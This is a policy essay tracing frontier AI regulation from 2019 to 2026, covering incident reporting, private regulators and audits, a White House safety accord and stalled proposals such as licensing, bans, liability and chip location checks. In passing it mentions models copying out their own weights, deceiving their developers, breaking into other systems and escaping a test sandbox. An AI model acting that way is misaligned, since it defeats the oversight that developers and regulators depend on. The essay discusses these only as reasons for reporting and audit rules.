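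Negotiators had also agreed on Article 55 before the three proposals of 2024, but researchers had more opportunity to influence the Code's details. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on responsible reporting, was a vice-chair of the Code's governance group. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches has no equivalent in Article 73. It explicitly covers a model copying out its own weights, which reflects a concern that safety researchers had raised for years.

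New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents comes from privacy and cybersecurity law. The EU's data protection regulation gives companies the same time to report a breach, and New York's financial regulator has applied a 72-hour limit to cybersecurity incidents at banks and insurers since 2017. SB 1047, a California bill sponsored by AI advocacy groups, had already proposed that limit for AI incidents, and its wording about a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred was nearly the same as that of New York's law.

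SB 53's fourth category of incident, which covers models that deceive their developers, is the clearest contribution from AI safety research. Product safety law does not need a rule about products that deceive their manufacturers, but Apollo and others had spent years testing AI models for this behaviour.

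## 2019 to 2026: outside audits, from a paper on regulatory markets to state law and a White House accord

Developers write incident reports for officials after something has gone wrong. An outside audit should find weaknesses earlier and let someone other than the developer judge them. The audit rules of 2026 draw on two lines of work. One began in 2019 with a plan to hand much of a regulator's job to private bodies. The other grew out of the 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues and deals with how to examine a frontier developer properly.

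### Regulators that companies choose and pay

Jack Clark was still at OpenAI when he wrote the 2019 plan with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who also had a position at OpenAI. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, started from governments' lack of money and technical staff. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The US National Science Foundation, which funds most academic computer science in the country, spent about $6 billion on all fields together. Clark and Hadfield wanted to attract some of the private money and talent to the problem of regulation. Their model works as follows:

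1. The government decides what regulation must achieve. It might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a limit on how easily hackers can get into a drone's software.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, after checking that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
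4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and enforces them, if necessary with fines. A regulator of self-driving cars might run software that searches the vehicles' data for risky behaviour.
5. The government keeps measuring the outcomes. If a regulator's clients do badly, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

This goes well beyond auditing, because these private regulators would write the rules as well as check companies against them. They would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not by offering less safety, since all of them would have to achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences. One regulator could hold licences in several countries, which would help with companies that operate internationally.

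Clark and Hadfield expected developers to share data more freely with a private contractor than with a government. They also imagined safety specialists leaving AI companies to start regulatory businesses, and gave OpenAI's safety and policy team as an example. Clark worked at OpenAI, and an AI company could easily prefer this plan to a powerful state agency. But the plan is stricter than self-regulation, since developers could not opt out or set their own goals. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later paper on the same model, adds that private regulators, through daily contact with companies, would learn things that legislators miss when they concentrate on a few well-known harms.

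### The incentive to be lenient

One weakness is that the regulated companies are also the regulators' customers, so a private regulator that wants more business has a reason to go easy on them. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged this, and their examples of failure include the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. Their remedy was the threat that a regulator would lose its licence. They also thought that competitors would help expose cheats, and that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies.

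Suppose two firms, Strict and Easy, both regulate drone makers. Strict's clients must fix every serious flaw before a launch, while Easy's clients get approval within a week, so clients move to Easy. A year later, hackers have taken over far more of Easy's drones than Strict's. The government sees the difference and revokes Easy's licence, and the remaining regulators learn that they could lose theirs if they are too lenient.

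The remedy is much weaker for the dangers that worry frontier AI researchers most. If Strict and Easy were checking safeguards against biological weapons, probably neither firm's clients would cause any deaths in the first year. The firms' records would look the same, and the first measurable difference might be a catastrophe. A government could instead attack the approved models itself to see which firm had missed more flaws. Clark and Hadfield suggested similar stress tests for drones. But the government would then need skilled testers of its own, and the plan was a response to the shortage of such people.

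Private regulators may also have too few customers. Clark and Hadfield warned that if only two or three companies build a type of AI, their business can't support several private regulators. The EU Code's chairs wrote their strictest chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, so private regulators of frontier AI would have more than two or three customers, but still very few.

### Independent verification organisations

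The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for a later version of this model in American states. In this version, a government approves private bodies, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI developers meet set standards.

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would let developers use a model's certification as a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. Developers would hire a verifier voluntarily to get this protection, whereas Clark and Hadfield's proposal would legally require them to buy regulation. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass, but it makes leniency more tempting because a lenient verifier could offer the same legal protection with less work for the developer.

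IVOs resemble Clark and Hadfield's private regulators enough that the 2019 plan is probably their main source. But approved private certifiers are much older than either, and Clark and Hadfield cited the private bodies that certify medical devices as a fairly encouraging example.

### AVERI and levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, later left OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Clark and Hadfield had imagined something close to this, with policy specialists leaving OpenAI to work on outside oversight, but AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes auditing and does not sell regulation. AVERI concentrates on what an auditor would have to see and do before anyone should believe the result, while Clark and Hadfield asked who should regulate and how to pay for it.

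In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the auditor examines the whole company, including its security and internal decisions, because a safe model can become dangerous if the company guards it badly. The auditor needs deep, timely access to confidential information and has to keep checking as the company and its models change.

The paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The scale measures how much confidence an audit can justify and does not directly measure how safe the company is. A developer could get a good result at the lowest level because the auditors had too little time to find its problems. The levels would help readers of audit reports, who might otherwise give a week of interviews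 the same weight as a year of unrestricted access.

### Audits in state law

California's legislators twice tried and failed to require audits of frontier developers. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and legislators deleted the audits from SB 53 before its final vote. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also required an annual audit, but it lost that requirement before it became law. Audits were evidently among the first provisions sponsors dropped when they needed votes or a signature.

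In 2026 three states enacted laws on outside audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, compares the laws. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators in Illinois and testified for the California bills.

| Law | What it does | Part of Clark and Hadfield's model |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results | Developers must buy the service |
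| California SB 813 | Tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs | A start on the standards |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit | The state controls who may sell the service |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill | Possibly licensing, if a later bill passes |

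No state has adopted the full regulatory markets model. Illinois requires developers to buy audits, while California regulates auditors but doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one. The two laws could work together if auditors on California's registry did the audits Illinois requires, but nobody seems to have designed them for that. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

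A registry is also weaker than the kind of licence Clark and Hadfield wanted. It shows the public who offers audits, and removal from it could be a real penalty, but it need not require anyone to test whether an auditor's clients are safer.

Illinois went furthest, by making outside audits binding law. The audits in the federal FRONTIER Act are still only proposed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Satya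 Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

A company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
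2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The language about breaking into systems reflects that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

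Under the third layer, the auditor judges the company's controls but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, such an auditor could usefully have asked whether the models' sandbox was really closed and whether staff would get an alert if a model left it. But the same auditor might have had nothing to say about whether OpenAI should have been testing models so capable of hacking with their safety filters off.

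The accord has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, report that Trump told reporters it would be "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were now taking responsibility. Zuckerberg also used the word "start", but did not express Amodei's support for slowing down.

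The September text set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on a schedule with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is due to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

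The companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December. Stan points out that no date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract that day. Oddly, the deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for companies to have any minimum standards to audit.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. The accord calls for an assessment of the controls, but under the December statement the team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which suggests continuous work on the models. Either reading is possible, and the two jobs require different people. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company count a test of a model as an audit. OpenAI had already counted its November agreements with METR and other evaluators towards the accord.

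### Who proposed the audit clause

Semafor and Politico reported that the accord as a whole was Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

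None of this establishes who suggested outside auditors. Zuckerberg is the most likely person, since he wrote the draft and later spoke about "multiple layers" of auditing, but Huang, an official or another company could have added the clause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an industry standards body, and the signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The resemblance is too general to be evidence that he influenced the accord, and a promise to meet does not create a standing body with staff and rules. Pichai, not Hassabis, signed for Google.

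The nonprofits could also have influenced the clause indirectly. By September 2026 AVERI had been promoting audits for months, Illinois had made them mandatory, and Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Any executive who followed AI policy would have known that outsiders wanted audits.

But the accord has an older and simpler source in financial auditing. American listed companies already have internal controls over their accounts, internal auditors, an external auditor and an independent audit committee of the board. Large ones must also have the external auditor assess whether the controls work. The accord applies the same four layers to model safety. Meta, Google and Nvidia had all been audited this way for years, so their chief executives did not need a paper on AI auditing to think of it. AVERI and others may have helped make audits seem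 like the natural response to a summer of accidents, but the accord contains nothing specific to their work, such as levels of assurance or a right to publish.

### Who checks the auditors

Supporters of AI audits like to compare them to financial audits above all, but the comparison helps their case less than they tend to admit. Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the threat of ruin had not stopped Andersen from approving them, and Enron was paying it slightly more for consulting than for auditing. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors can sell to their audit clients and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The White House accord copied the structure of company auditing but left out both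 protections.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) makes the related complaint that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to exclude the biggest risks from its assessment, and customers might take the favourable report as approval of everything. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but she is right about the gap, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord.

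Payment is the hardest part of auditor independence to fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and on alternatives. Someone other than the company could choose the auditor, as in the law Anthropic has proposed, or developers could pay into a common fund. Either would do more than a disclosure rule, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

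**Standards.** Auditors also need a standard to check companies against, and according to Krywko, there is still none for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. The Transparency Coalition calls the voluntary risk management framework that NIST published in 2023 the only generally recognised one. This claim overlooks the EU's Code of Practice, which is much more specific about catastrophic risks, but neither document lists requirements that a company can clearly pass or fail.

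Without an outside standard, auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own promises. This is worth doing, since nobody could check those promises properly before. But a company with a weak policy is more likely to get a clean report than one with a demanding policy. If customers and investors pay attention only to the result, audits could push companies to promise less. California's working groups may eventually produce a better standard, but the companies will have hired their auditors under the accord long before then.

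Accountants have moved faster in an easier area. According to Desai, the American accounting profession's main body and the company AIUC now offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Regular retesting suits a technology that changes quickly. But the service is for businesses that buy AI agents, and it doesn't give auditors a way to judge defences against a biological weapon or a model that hides what it is doing.

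Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Hardly any organisation could audit a frontier developer today by that standard. The standard may be too strict for the accord, since checking whether an alarm works takes less expertise than building the model that might set it off. Desai's standard is easier to meet. She wants technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, to work with assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence.

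Even that is difficult when six companies have to hire an auditor by the same date. People who understand frontier models can usually earn more by building them. The small group of nonprofits with relevant experience already works for several of the signatories and has its own research to do. The best auditors might be able to insist on good terms because they are scarce. But the accord doesn't require a company to hire the best ones, and a company in a hurry can turn to a general assurance firm that asks for less access.

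## Proposals that were not adopted, 2019 to 2026

An annual audit requirement became law in Illinois after failing twice in California. Six other ideas had made less progress by December 2026, though Congress was still negotiating over one and part of another was about to take effect in the EU.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise an AI company makes in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), from what is now GovAI, proposed the idea. The money could pay to retrain people who had lost their jobs to automation, or support them if no jobs were left. It could also go to poor countries, which would probably receive little of the revenue from an American tax.

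The amount owed is calculated like income tax, except that the brackets are percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If gross world product were $100 trillion, somewhat less than it is now, the rates would change at $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

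| Annual profit | Calculation | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Below the first threshold | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | 1% of $400 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | 1% of $900 billion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $9 billion + 20% of $1 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $5 trillion | $9 billion + 20% of $4 trillion | $809 billion | 16.2% |

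No company has yet earned close to $1 trillion in a year, so signing would have cost very little so far. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost in 2019 to a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. They expected the world economy to be much larger by then, so the company would owe $488 billion a year. They assumed it would pay this forever and that each year of delay made the money worth 10% less. On those assumptions, the promise cost about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given away in 2015. The low expected cost also made the promise easier to justify under American company law, which lets directors make gifts that are reasonable at the time they promise them.

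The promise was cheap only because the profits were distant and unlikely. With a 10% chance of those profits and payments starting in ten years, the same calculation gives about $170 billion. Any company that might ever sign therefore had a strong reason to do so early, but no major company did. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved as "No" in early 2025.

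OpenAI came closest to adopting the proposal. It helped fund the longer version, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published under the same title. In March 2019, before either paper appeared, it had capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing AI profits might be better than the windfall clause, but thought it would be easier to persuade individual companies than political majorities. By 2026 politicians were showing more interest. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public fund that would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The bill, published by his office, quotes proposals for public funds from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has also suggested giving the government 5% of each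 leading developer; its own 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation. Sharing AI profits has therefore been proposed in legislation, but through public ownership, which owes more to existing sovereign wealth funds than to the windfall clause.

### Licences for frontier models

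Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The regulator can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later. Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences as one option two months later. The idea had precedents, since drug companies and nuclear power stations have needed licences for decades.

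Two bills came close to the idea. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the US Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the options to consider include nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely. The second bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

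Neither bill has become law, though critics think the government's secret access system of 2026 has a similar effect to licensing. A licensing agency would need a standard for deciding which models are safe, and nobody has a good one. Licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can best afford to apply, from new competitors. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

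### A pause, a compute cap or a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI four months later.

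A compute cap is a law or treaty that would forbid training runs above a certain number of operations, a limit that is easier to measure than "more powerful than GPT-4". The limit would be lowered as algorithms improved. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty of this kind in late 2023, but no government has put one forward.

The ban that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is instead based on capability. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the law could lose its right to exist, and individuals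 could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to do this. Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes the whole bill, but this drafting problem is real. The main definition may also be too broad, because "match or exceed" covers systems that only match human ability as well as those far beyond it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might already count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but as written it could take existing products off the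 market.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Republican-controlled Congress was very unlikely to pass it, since members could not agree on much milder rules. Opponents of an American pause also argue that China would not pause. Some people who want strict regulation opposed the bill too. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support.

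### An international agency or joint laboratory

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. In an AI version, countries would declare their large data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. A month earlier, Ian Hogarth had suggested in an essay that governments move the most dangerous research into one highly secure facility and forbid it everywhere else. People who favour a joint laboratory often compare it to CERN, the European centre for particle physics, although other laboratories have always been free to do particle physics too.

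Neither design has reached the first step of adoption. The UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can carry out inspections. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. At about the same time, technology executives were urging the UN to act, according to the headline of Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

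An agency without the United States and China would have few frontier developers to inspect, and each country fears that the other would cheat. Sanders compares the problem to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Those two governments reached agreements despite trusting each other very little, but they could count missiles. An AI agreement would be harder to verify because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

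### Strict liability

Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, causing $50 million of harm, and the developer had taken every normal precaution. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would probably get nothing from the developer, because it would have to show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer could have to pay anyway, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

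The threat of liability works less well for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. He made the fullest case for liability as a defence against extreme risks, but the European Parliament had already recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020.

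The main American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let the federal government, state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last claim involves strict liability, and according to PolicyRisk the bill limits that liability if the company using the model made a major unauthorised change to it. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which the National Law Review says could raise questions of fairness. Two more senators cosponsored it in March 2026. It had not become law by June, when a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images.

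The EU has gone further and adopted part of the strict liability idea. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but the EU had already revised its general law on defective products to include software and AI. Member states must apply the new version to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove that a developer was careless, though they will usually have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The law covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. It dates from 1985, and the revision owes little to AI policy groups.

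### Controls built into chips

No government has enacted Shavit's 2023 plan to have chips save evidence about training runs, or stronger usage controls that would prevent a chip from doing work its owner had no permission to do. Congress has taken up a simpler control, location checks. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, included these checks in a January 2024 report on governable chips.

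One method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that identifies it, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long this took. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

A chip in Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so it could not respond to a server there in less than about 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

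The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that checking the location of exported chips would let the US export more of them, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The bill's requirements have since loosened. The text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. Under the March 2026 version, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspectors should arrive without warning, as they can at nuclear sites, because a smuggler could otherwise move the evidence first.

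The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer over diverted Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the bill would go into the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November.

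The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. A milder bill, which would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, has gone further. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

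### Why these ideas stalled and others did not

The table compares the six ideas with three that became binding law.

| Idea | Cost to AI developers | Needs other countries | Existing legal basis | Company already did it | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Low | No | No | Yes | Binding law |
| Reports on large training runs | Low | No | Yes, in the US | No | Binding law |
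| Annual outside audits | Moderate | No | No | Rarely | Binding law in Illinois |
| Windfall clause | Very low until profits are huge | No | Yes, contract law | OpenAI had a similar rule | None |
| Licences | High if refused | No | No | No | Proposed rule |
| Pause, cap or ban | Very high | Disputed | No | Short pauses in 2026 | Proposed rule for a pause and ban |
| International agency | Depends on its powers | Yes | No | No | None |
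| Strict liability | High after an accident | No | Yes, product law | No | Binding law in the EU, in part |
| Chip location checks | Low, since chipmakers bear most of it | No | Yes, export law | Not publicly | Proposed rule |

Cost explains much of why proposals were not adopted, since the most expensive ones were seldom taken up. But the windfall clause was the cheapest of the proposed commitments for several years, and no major developer made it. High costs to companies do not always stop a government from acting, either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off its two newest models within hours.

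The need for international agreement is probably enough to explain why there is no inspection agency. It also makes a unilateral ban harder to defend. It cannot explain why the US did not adopt licensing or liability rules, because a country can adopt either on its own.

Governments can adopt proposals much faster when they already have the legal power to act, as happened with President Biden's reporting requirement and the 2026 rule on remote access to chips. But the Commerce Department still has not finished the identity-check rule that the 2021 order called for. California had no such existing power when it passed SB 53.

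Company practice clearly helped safety frameworks become law. But developers were not routinely reporting their training runs to governments before the 2023 order required it, and no legislature copied OpenAI's limit on its investors' returns, which lasted six years.

Most of the adopted ideas also make a company disclose information, run tests or allow outside checks, while letting it keep its profits and decide for itself what to build and release. The main exception is the EU's power to take a general-purpose model off the market, which the Commission has not used.

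One explanation for this pattern is that governments adopted the proposals they could carry out, and that the failed proposals were mostly premature. In 2023 officials knew little about frontier models, and a licensing agency would have had no reliable standard to apply, but a reporting duty did not need one.

The ideas that passed may have done so because they restrained companies so little. When legislators had a strong and a weak version of the same idea, they tended to pass the weak one. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, and the chip bill gained less strict alternatives to tracking while it was pending.

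The first reading is more convincing for an international agency or a global compute cap, which would be hard to run even with political support. The second better fits proposals for AI liability in the United States. Courts there have applied strict liability to defective products since the 1960s, whereas Illinois required audits before anyone had agreed on what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. If workability had decided which proposals were adopted, liability should have been easier to adopt than audits.

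If Congress leaves location checks out of the defence bill because it considers them too difficult, it will be disagreeing with Nvidia, which reportedly thought they were not.

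## Joint authorship, funding and staff movement: who should get the credit

It is hard to credit a single organisation with the ideas that became law, because people from companies, universities and nonprofits often wrote the proposals together and then changed jobs. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that mentioned 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold, has 24 authors, and most later rules on frontier models resemble some part of it.

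### What the 24 authors proposed

The paper starts with three problems. A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, sometimes after its release, when users find better prompts or connect it to new tools. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model. Models also spread quickly. In early 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing, would miss many of these dangers, so the paper argues that regulation should start during development.

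They proposed three building blocks:

1. Safety standards, which AI researchers, ethicists, academics and consumer representatives would help to write and keep up to date.
2. Information for regulators, through registration, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest work, licences to release or even develop a model.

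They also sketched a protocol that tied a model's release to its test results. A model with no apparent severe risks would face no extra limits. If only some uses were dangerous, the developer would add safeguards such as identity checks on users. If the risks were severe and nobody could reduce them enough, the developer would not release the model and would consider deleting it. The protocol is close to an if-then commitment, and it came out two months before METR and Anthropic published theirs. The authors thank Holden Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments the same year, among others for feedback.

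The table counts anyone with a post at an AI company in the first row, and everyone else by the first employer listed.

| Employer in July 2023 | Authors | Of the six lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (OpenAI 4, Google DeepMind 2, Microsoft 1, Cohere 1) | 8 | 3 |
| Harvard, with contract work for OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 9 | 3 |
| Universities | 4 | 0 |
| A law firm | 2 | 0 |

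*Frontier AI Regulation* had eight authors who worked at AI companies, a minority of the total, and one of them, Gillian Hadfield, was also a professor at Toronto. OpenAI's role looks larger in the paper's contribution notes, which credit three people with setting its direction as well as with writing and research: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. But both contact authors, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek, worked outside the companies. Depending on the measure, the paper came mostly from OpenAI, mostly from think tanks or equally from both.

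The organisations have not settled who should get the credit. OpenAI and GovAI each list *Frontier AI Regulation* among their own publications, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has also posted it. Each could truthfully tell a donor or a senator that its people helped develop the proposals. But a note on the first page says the authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim, so none of the organisations was committed to the proposals. Within two years, Sam Altman was arguing against government approval before release, although two of his employees had helped write the paper, which discusses licences as an option. Sara Hooker of Cohere, one of the paper's 24 authors, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds.

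Soon after publication, Anderljung said the paper's main value was in bringing together authors from many organisations, which he thought justified some weakening of the recommendations. He also thought that loud calls from companies for strict rules could backfire because people would suspect their motives. Anderljung himself wanted stricter versions of what the paper proposed, so it doesn't look as if OpenAI's staff had talked a reluctant think tank into regulation, even though a sceptic might see joint authorship as a good way to hide companies' motives.

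The individual authors are easier to trace than the institutions. At least six authors had already worked on related proposals: Hadfield on regulatory markets, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin on verifiable claims, O'Keefe on the windfall clause, Jess Whittlestone on government monitoring, and Yonadav Shavit on inspecting training runs.

### Where the authors went

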